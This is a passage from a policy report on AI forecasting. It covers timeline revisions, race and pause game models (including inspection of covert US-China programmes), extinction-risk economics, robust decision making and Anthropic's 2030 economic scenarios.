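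The original story, *AI 2027*, looked better on this point. The team estimated that a speed-up of 1.7 came five months earlier than in the story. But in February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put AI's boost to research at only about 17 percent of what the story had predicted for that date. Either the boost grew extraordinarily fast in nine months or one of the estimates is badly wrong. If the speed-up was at the low end of METR's range and AI's share was still 80 percent, AI's contribution would be only 1.24, and the August model's error would be much smaller.

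On the other measures, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. They later raised this estimate to 75 percent. The result depends on the averaging method. Giving equal weight to every prediction, instead of every category, raised the February figure to about 75 percent.

### Other forecasters and the sceptics

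Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Todd's own projections from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

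These results are evidence against the view that company leaders' forecasts are mostly hype. But anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look good after 18 months of unusually fast progress, and the same leaders could look reckless after a slowdown.

Some sceptics doubt that the time horizon measures the work that matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their AI handles real research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. If the METR-based horizon and OpenAI's internal one both doubled every four months, OpenAI's would trail by about 20 months, but it grew much more slowly than that between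 June and October.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate is only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. On software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, the horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though the author had expected a factor of four. AI evidently has different time horizons for different kinds of task. Which one to extrapolate depends on how much of AI research a computer can check, which METR's trend doesn't measure.

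Others accept the evidence of acceleration but doubt the forecasters' conclusions. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks more computing power for experiments may explain much of the speed-up, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. METR's evidence also covers only AI research. AI could automate that research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and the AI Futures Model largely assumes this problem won't arise.

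Among people who take short timelines seriously, reactions ranged from alarm to irritation. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Cotra's view that METR's report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Häggström wanted to stop development almost immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting, and that many of them were only catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months before.

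### Judging a forecast before the event

None of the milestones has been reached, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet. One 4 percent surprise doesn't refute a model, because a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised that badly about once in 25 forecasts. But the November surprise is more damaging than a typical surprise of that size, because it concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which the rest of the model depends on. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the new forecasts will have been wrong about something all the forecasters thought likely.

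Forecasters should revise their forecasts as often as the evidence warrants, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and then shortened them three times in 2026. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, but they would also be expected if the forecasters were reacting too slowly to new evidence, as Mowshowitz suspected.

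A good forecasting record in one area may not carry over to another. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly anticipated the size of the largest training run in 2024, as well as chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the scenario's technical predictions held up, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. A government can therefore give these forecasters' views on capabilities more weight than their views on how other governments will respond.

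Officials also need to know which part of a forecast their decision depends on. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, but his 10 percent date stayed near the middle of 2027. An agency that needed 18 months to prepare, and thought a 10 percent chance justified the expense, would have had the same reason to start in December 2025 under either forecast. If it had planned around the median instead, the first forecast would have led it to postpone its start to the end of 2030. It would then have learned in November 2026 that Lifland expected an even more advanced system in 2027.

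## What can models of AI races and pauses tell negotiators?

A government that takes the shorter forecasts seriously may want AI companies to slow down, but it will worry that a rival country would use the time to catch up. Researchers have built simple models of how rivals behave in an AI race, how much risk the benefits of AI could justify, and how long two countries could keep to a pause.

### A race in which teams can skip safety work

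In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

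When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by skipping precautions, but when µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins. The model also includes a parameter for enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

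s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2, two bitter enemies (e = 1) therefore take every precaution. Five bitter enemies choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The teams behave differently once they know more.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster if e = 1 and µ = 2 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 and µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
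| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will rarely win by being careful, so it takes risks, and it sometimes wins because its rival is even weaker. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous even if both teams are very capable.

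Nobody can measure µ or e, so the percentages mean little outside the model. Its useful results are the kind Levins preferred, which show the direction of an effect. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a smaller reward for cutting corners. The risk is never higher when rivals know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know some. But the table shows that letting rivals see each other's capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than letting them see only their own, so that comparison is less useful to someone who doesn't know the parameters.

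The result from Armstrong and colleagues is a reason for caution about revealing how close a race is when nothing restrains the racers. It isn't an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) kept the comparison between states of knowledge and applied it to countries. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), their central question is how risk depends on uncertainty about capabilities and on how decisive the race is.

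### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

A race model can show that rivals take more risk than they would like, but not how much risk would be reasonable. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) addresses that question. Jones is the economist whose growth equation underlies the takeoff models.

Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

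g > δ × v

Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent, society should keep using it until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, society should stop at once, because 2 × 6 is more than 10.

The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive. How fast it rises depends on η, which measures how quickly extra money loses value, as it does in the climate models. When η is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When η is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, so society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk.

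In a second version, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk it should accept.

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when η is 2, because welfare then has a ceiling. If a year of life today is worth 6, a year of infinitely rich life is worth only 7. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway. Infinite wealth therefore adds only half a point out of 7, which justifies a risk of at most about 7 percent.

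This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, since each one is worth as much as the last. In the final column, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When η is 2, this assumption alone raises the acceptable risk from 5 percent to 29 percent. Nobody knows whether AI would double lifespans, or whether slower and safer AI could provide the same medicine a little later.

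Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and doesn't claim to show whether society should shut AI down. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree and that their view could justify more caution.

The model helps explain why two governments that agree on all the facts about AI might still disagree about whether to pause it. If η is 2, people who consume half as much as Americans value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, they would accept AI that Americans would reject.

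### When to launch superintelligence

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added this option, but Houlden reported in August 2025 that a coding error had distorted the results on pausing. With the error corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies the timing in more detail, and counts only the interests of people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now lengthens the average life when

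(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. During a year's wait, about one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies, but researchers have time to make the launch safer. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 percent to 82, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. Because the loss and the gain are nearly equal, the best delay is only eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.

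The best delay can change greatly with assumptions about what people value. In one case Bostrom calculates, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year. Without discounting, the best choice is to launch at once. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. And if extra years of life lose some of their value as lives get longer, the best delay is 4.4 years.

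In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is often to build it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. This advice depends on the assumption about when safety research works best.

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and that most people would never accept such odds in exchange for a very long life. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention asking for their consent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper expected people to quote the calculation in support of faster AI development, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but that it might be one part of a better view. He also warns in the paper that the analysis doesn't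 imply any particular policy, and an online version opens with advice not to fixate on the numbers.

The critics are right that the 97 percent figure is unsuitable as a guide to policy, because it comes entirely from dividing 40 by 1,400 and contains no evidence about AI. But counting future generations doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. When Jones gave the future more weight, with η at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. When Jones also assumed that AI would lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rose to 91 percent, partly because the population in the model then grew faster forever.

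Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Some countries might cheat in secret, and computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

### How long could the US and China keep to a pause?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines those two problems in a model that grew out of proposals such as the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China stop improving their best AI systems from 2035 to 2040. In the model, a leading country and a following one both stop improving their AI systems but continue their safety research, and the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause progresses faster.

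In the main example, the follower is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a follower starts cheating during a pause, the faster it catches up. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would detect a follower that started on the first day before it caught up, but not one that started a year later.

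Each country gets a payoff of 1 from a race, 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 from cheating without an answer. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating therefore pays unless the chance of getting away with it is below

(2.5 − 1) / (3.2 − 1) = 68 percent

If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they miss it for w months is e^(−mw). Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Both conditions can hold only if the time available to respond is at least

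w = ln(2.2/1.5) × 27/1.5 ≈ 6.9 months

Gan describes cooperation as "supportable" through month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need only about 3.4 months to respond, and cooperation is supportable for as long as the game applies, which is through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need 13.8 months to respond but have only 12 even at the start, so cooperation is never supportable.

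### Where month 18.9 comes from

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The project suggested that AI would take 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, and that the chance of an AI takeover at full speed was 75 percent. It gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. It also estimated that the US was four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped.

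Gan calls the calibration illustrative. It relies on an assumption about the growth of computing power, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, noting that there is no evidence of how much countries value survival or control.

The two most striking inputs, the length of the takeoff and the 75 percent risk, have little or no effect on the date. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves it from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The date doesn't depend on the 75 percent risk because the game uses lower risks of 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. When Gan used the scenario's own risks, a race at the start was so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The leader's threat to respond became credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation could be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

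Other changes matter more.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
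| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

The date also depends on what counts as successful cheating. Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader's paused systems. But in the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and completes its takeoff in month 39.6, ahead of even a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response. If the follower must finish first to gain a decisive advantage, this kind of cheating doesn't succeed, and the calculation of month 18.9 doesn't apply.

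The effect of a pause depends on a similar assumption about whether the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If it can, a two-year mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If the other country's programme carries on after the first country finishes, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent.

A pause can also be "supportable" even if cheating would probably succeed. When monitoring is just sufficient to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for even at half the price.

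### What a negotiator can use

Month 18.9 is falsely precise if a negotiator quotes it alone. The finding that response time shrinks is much more reliable. It appeared in every variation Gan tried in which countries had any time to respond at the start. It also has a simple cause, which is that the same secret programme runs faster on more chips.

Negotiators should therefore ask how long a secret programme would take to catch up, because they can't tell this from the visible lead. They could require inspectors to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart. They could also try to limit the growth of computing power. In the model, catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so an effective limit would keep it from shrinking.

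Cheap verification is valuable throughout the model, and most valuable when the competitors are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but not at half that cost.

Besides the cost of inspectors and equipment, verification carries a security risk because it requires openness. Gan notes that the model leaves out this risk, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used to explain why arms control is rare. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that if inspections revealed a very close race and the agreement then collapsed, that knowledge could make the race more reckless. The best inspection methods would show whether a country was complying and reveal little else about its AI.

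IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint trials could begin before either country agreed to pause, and they would show how much monitoring costs. That cost is one of the two inputs that affect Gan's date the most, and nobody has measured it yet.

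## How should models be built, checked and presented for decisions about AI?

Gan tested the pause model by changing its inputs one at a time. Modellers often skip such checks. In their 2020 manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues urged anyone who relies on a model to insist on them.

"Five ways to ensure that models serve society", a manifesto published in Nature in 2020, calls on modellers to test their assumptions, resist complexity for its own sake, disclose the interests and values behind a model, consider the effects of a number once people start quoting it, and admit what they don't know. One of its examples of excessive complexity is the US government's model of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. The model had 286 sub-models, and regulators wanted it to predict safety over a million years. But estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste varied by a factor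 of a thousand, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered.

Saltelli and colleagues recommend testing assumptions with global sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller runs the model many times and varies everything uncertain at once, including the equations. Changing one input at a time explores much less. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square, and runs that change one input from the centre all lie inside the largest circle that fits in it, which covers 79 percent of the square. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25 percent of the equivalent box, so these runs miss nearly all the combinations in which several inputs are extreme together.

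Three of the manifesto's authors tried this on forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate. They varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the equation linking the two, and the highest estimate was more than five times the lowest. This is good evidence that the method uncovers hidden uncertainty, but there is much less evidence that it leads to better decisions.

Tadepalli's takeoff simulations all used the same equations. A global analysis would also switch between equations, such as the two in Whitfill and Wu. Someone has to decide how often to use each equation, and that choice affects the overall range, so it is safer to report the results for each equation separately.

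### Comparing models on one question

Studies using a single model rarely vary its structure, partly because the alternatives are hard to see when working with only that model, according to *Process and Policy Insights from Intercomparing Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (2024). Energy researchers have compared different teams' models since 1976, when Stanford University set up the Energy Modeling Forum. Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), in *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, explain that a preoccupation with detailed numerical results had made large energy models less influential. At the forum, modellers and the people who use their results agree on a question, each team runs the same cases, and the group works out why the answers differ.

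The forum's first study asked how much scarce energy would hurt the economy. The answer depended mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution, in this case between energy and the other things businesses use. If energy makes up 4 percent of costs and its supply falls to a fraction E of normal, a simple version of the calculation gives output as

Y = (0.04 × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.96)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Halving the energy supply reduces output by 4 percent if the elasticity σ is 0.5, by 11 percent if it is 0.2, and by 29 percent if it is 0.1. Knowing this, the modellers could argue about σ instead of about whole models. The dispute over a software explosion depends on a similar elasticity.

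The Stanford Energy Modeling Forum says its comparisons have resolved many policy questions, such as the value of flexibility about where and when to cut emissions, but it is judging its own work. The COVID-19 hubs provide stronger evidence, because researchers scored the forecasts against outcomes and the combined forecast did best.

Economic forecasts for AI need such a comparison. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3 percent a year, while some technologists expect as much as 30 percent. One recent growth model produces either explosive growth or business as usual, depending on its assumptions.

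The teams would first have to agree on definitions. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI also affects 30 percent of tasks, but growth is 15.4 percent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second model covers only the United States and its 30 percent includes some tasks in which AI assists a worker. Growth in any year also depends on how fast the share of automated tasks is rising, so the teams would need to use the same path for that share as well as the same endpoint.

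An AI forum would also need the company data that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, and some models that don't build on Jones's growth equation. Officials should help choose the question, which might be how many months of warning a government would get between a doubling in the pace of AI progress and the full automation of AI research.

### Choosing a policy that fails in few futures

A government may have to act before modellers settle such disagreements. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for this situation around 2000. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, used it in a study of the Colorado River with the seven states that share the water.

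Analysts start by writing down what they can't predict, what the government could do, how a model connects the two, and what counts as failure. In the Colorado study, one outcome that counted as failure was the water level in Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, dropping below an elevation of 1,000 feet.

They then run each policy through thousands of possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. In this case, the futures combined different river flows and levels of demand. A computer searches the failed runs for shared conditions. Under the existing rules, Lake Mead was in danger when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The historical average was about 15 million, so the danger didn't depend on an extreme climate forecast.

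Finally, the analysts change the policy to cope with those conditions and run everything again. The Colorado team tested packages of conservation, water reuse and desalination, with some measures starting only when warning signs appeared. The packages failed in fewer futures than the existing rules, but none prevented every failure.

The study found a real weakness. Since 2000 the Colorado River has carried only about 12.5 million acre-feet a year, and in 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since the 1930s. Yet in 2025 the states were still arguing about who should take less water. Robust decision making can show where a policy fails, but it can't make people accept the sacrifices needed to fix it.

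Analysts choose which futures to include, so the share of futures in which a policy fails isn't its probability of failing, as with Tadepalli's simulations. But once they know which conditions cause failure, they can work out a break-even probability for those conditions, as the reservoir council did for the weed.

Advocates have proposed using the method for AI governance, with simulated companies, governments and users in place of rivers and reservoirs, but these proposals are still outlines. The Colorado team could use hydrologists' well-tested model of the river, whereas nobody has a well-tested model of how AI companies and governments will behave. An AI study would therefore have to run each policy through several rival models and look for policies that perform acceptably in most of them.

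### Can one policy suit both short and long timelines?

In the debate over *AI 2027*, one reader doubted that any plan could suit every timeline. This is a dilemma for an individual, who has to choose between influencing today's government and building expertise for later. A government employs many people and can do both, so it faces a dilemma only when a policy would help in one future and do harm in another.

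In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare a future in which AI spreads gradually, as earlier technologies did, with one in which it could become an uncontrollable superintelligence.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
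| Limits on who can obtain powerful AI | Concentrates power and weakens resilience | Might help to contain it |
| Support for open models and competition | Spreads power and makes defences widely available | Might make it harder to control |

They call the policies in the top row "no regret" and hope that people with very different views can agree on them. They would also cautiously pursue those in the bottom row while preparing to change course. Changing course could be difficult, because nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

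A policy that helps in every future can still be inadequate in some. Incident reporting would be useful if AI companies automated their research next year, but it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe by itself. Calling a policy "no regret" means only that it does some good and little harm. Robust decision making shows where a policy is inadequate, because it requires analysts to define failure.

Whether a government can wait and adapt depends on how long it needs to respond. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 left less than 14 months to prepare. A government that needed two years to pass a law and hire inspectors would be too late if it started then. One that had already passed the law and needed three months to activate it would have time. If the forecast turned out to be decades too early, the second government would have spent money on inspectors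 it did not yet need.

So a policy can suit both timelines if governments prepare early and take the expensive steps only when a warning sign appears. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help with irreversible decisions that governments must make before the sign appears, such as whether to let companies publish very powerful models.

### Resilience without agreement on forecasts

On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out a position that depends much less on dates. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will hold back its effects. They want a broad range of defences besides making AI systems behave as intended, and they call resilience the most neglected.

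Resilience here means the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better protected against a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system launches it and whether it comes in 2027 or 2040. The hospital's managers can prepare without knowing when AI will automate research, a question on which experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

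Forecasts still affect how much to spend and how soon. A government that expects much stronger hacking tools within a year should secure its hospitals' computers before it reforms its universities. Resilience also can't replace prevention for a disaster that nobody recovers from, so people who think such a disaster is likely will want prevention as well.

Governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges. They could justify the spending more easily if they could measure its results. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to advanced AI and how resilient. It starts from the observation that testing a model before release does little to predict harm, which also depends on how widely people use the model and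 what they connect it to.

### How three scenarios became evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published economic scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. The scenarios describe the US economy in 2030 under three sets of assumptions, and they are a good test of how to present a model.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI could help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
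| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The full model has dozens of parameters, but a reader can reproduce much of the difference in output by multiplying the first three rows:

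rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × tasks × use × gain

The 0.6 is workers' current share of income. The gain has to be in logarithms, which makes it 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. The formula gives 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, close to the model's 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. In the model, the economy also adds capital, which brings the total effect on GDP to more than twice these figures.

Korinek and colleagues follow several of the practices in the manifesto. They state that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic's public website, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets anyone change the main assumptions and lists criticisms that the company hasn't yet resolved. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

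They also test their assumption about how easily the economy can add capital, which they had not measured and had kept the same in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but 9.2 percent lower if capital is harder to add. So a government can't use the model to determine whether the average worker would gain or lose.

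Most of their tests change one number at a time, but a footnote combines the capabilities and use of AI from the substantial scenario with the disruption from the extreme one, and makes capital hard to add. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but keeping knowledge workers' income where it would have been without AI would take 84 percent of the gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. None of the three headline scenarios shows AI enriching the country only moderately and leaving so little of the gain for anything else. Global sensitivity analysis is meant to find results like this.

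#### What the public said

The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new kind of job. They didn't ask about economic growth. Instead, they used the model to calculate economic outcomes from the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

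The growth figure of 5.3 percent combines Americans' views about AI with Anthropic's model of the economy, so it would be wrong to report it as the growth Americans expect. The median answer, that AI would save about a third of the time on a task suited to it, also hides a split among respondents. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on such a task, and 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

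#### Moll and Imas's reply

On 9 September, the day news outlets reported the scenarios, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas published *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), an essay arguing that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In support, they noted that even in Anthropic's model, growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario.

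That fact is not evidence of how likely such growth is, because Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs for each case. They could have made double-digit growth the most common result by adding two more extreme scenarios. Their model also stops in 2030, while Moll and Imas's claim runs to about 2040. The model leaves out advanced robots and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up, and Korinek and colleagues think its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low.

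Moll had commented on a draft of the paper, so unfamiliarity with it is an unlikely explanation. The word "extreme" may have contributed, because it sounds like a judgment of probability. A label that describes the assumption, such as "AI does half of knowledge work", would be harder to misread that way.

The essay has stronger arguments. Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for explosive growth, including fast automation across the whole economy, enough buyers for the extra output, and no wave of destructive cyberattacks. They also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then naming a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, so anyone can check their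 view against the outcome.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a different lesson from the extreme scenario. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes him as saying that "policymakers should get ready to spend", since growth that fast would bring in a lot of tax revenue. Clark first stated the condition, that growth would have to be that fast, but a headline could easily leave it out, as happened with the condition attached to Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths.

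Scenarios are more useful when they come with signs that show which one is unfolding. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would reveal how fast AI is improving and spreading. In the paper's three scenarios, AI's share of work tasks would rise from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 2.2, 3.9 or 7.5 percent by the start of 2028. GDP would barely differ between scenarios by then, so a statistics agency that wanted early warning should measure how people use AI at work rather than wait for the growth figures.

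### Who could commission and check the models

AI companies have the data and staff to build such models, but they have a stake in the results. Research institutes can provide alternatives. In RAND's simulation of growth to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year than one that limits AI to tools. RAND says its scenarios aren't predictions. The faster-growth scenario also assumes that people have solved AI's safety problems, so an official couldn't use the comparison to decide whether agents are worth the risk.

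Three kinds of public body could arrange independent checks. One example is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It brings together about a hundred experts and is backed by some 30 countries. Like the IPCC, it reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. Its 2026 edition used OECD scenarios that range from stalled progress to rapid acceleration by 2030. The report could go further by publishing rival models' results and assumptions side by side and stating how much its experts trust each model, as the IPCC did for climate models in 2013.

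The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize existing research every year without prescribing policy. Its wide membership could help it set definitions that China and the United States both accept. But the panel depends on others to do the modelling. For its own summaries, the IPCC could draw on decades of organized comparisons between climate models.

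Government institutes are better placed to commission that work because they have budgets and some access to unreleased AI models. So far they have mostly tested AI systems. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months, a trend that other forecasters can check. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has compared Chinese models with American ones. The UK's Government Office for Science went beyond testing in 2023 by publishing five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI falls short of expectations, so that officials could try out policies against them.

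An institute could start by giving one question to a few teams, including at least one that rejects the usual equations. It could give every team the same inputs, have them record their predictions for the following year, and publish the results whether or not they suit the government. Company data could stay confidential if the institute's own staff ran the models on it and reported how much the answers changed.
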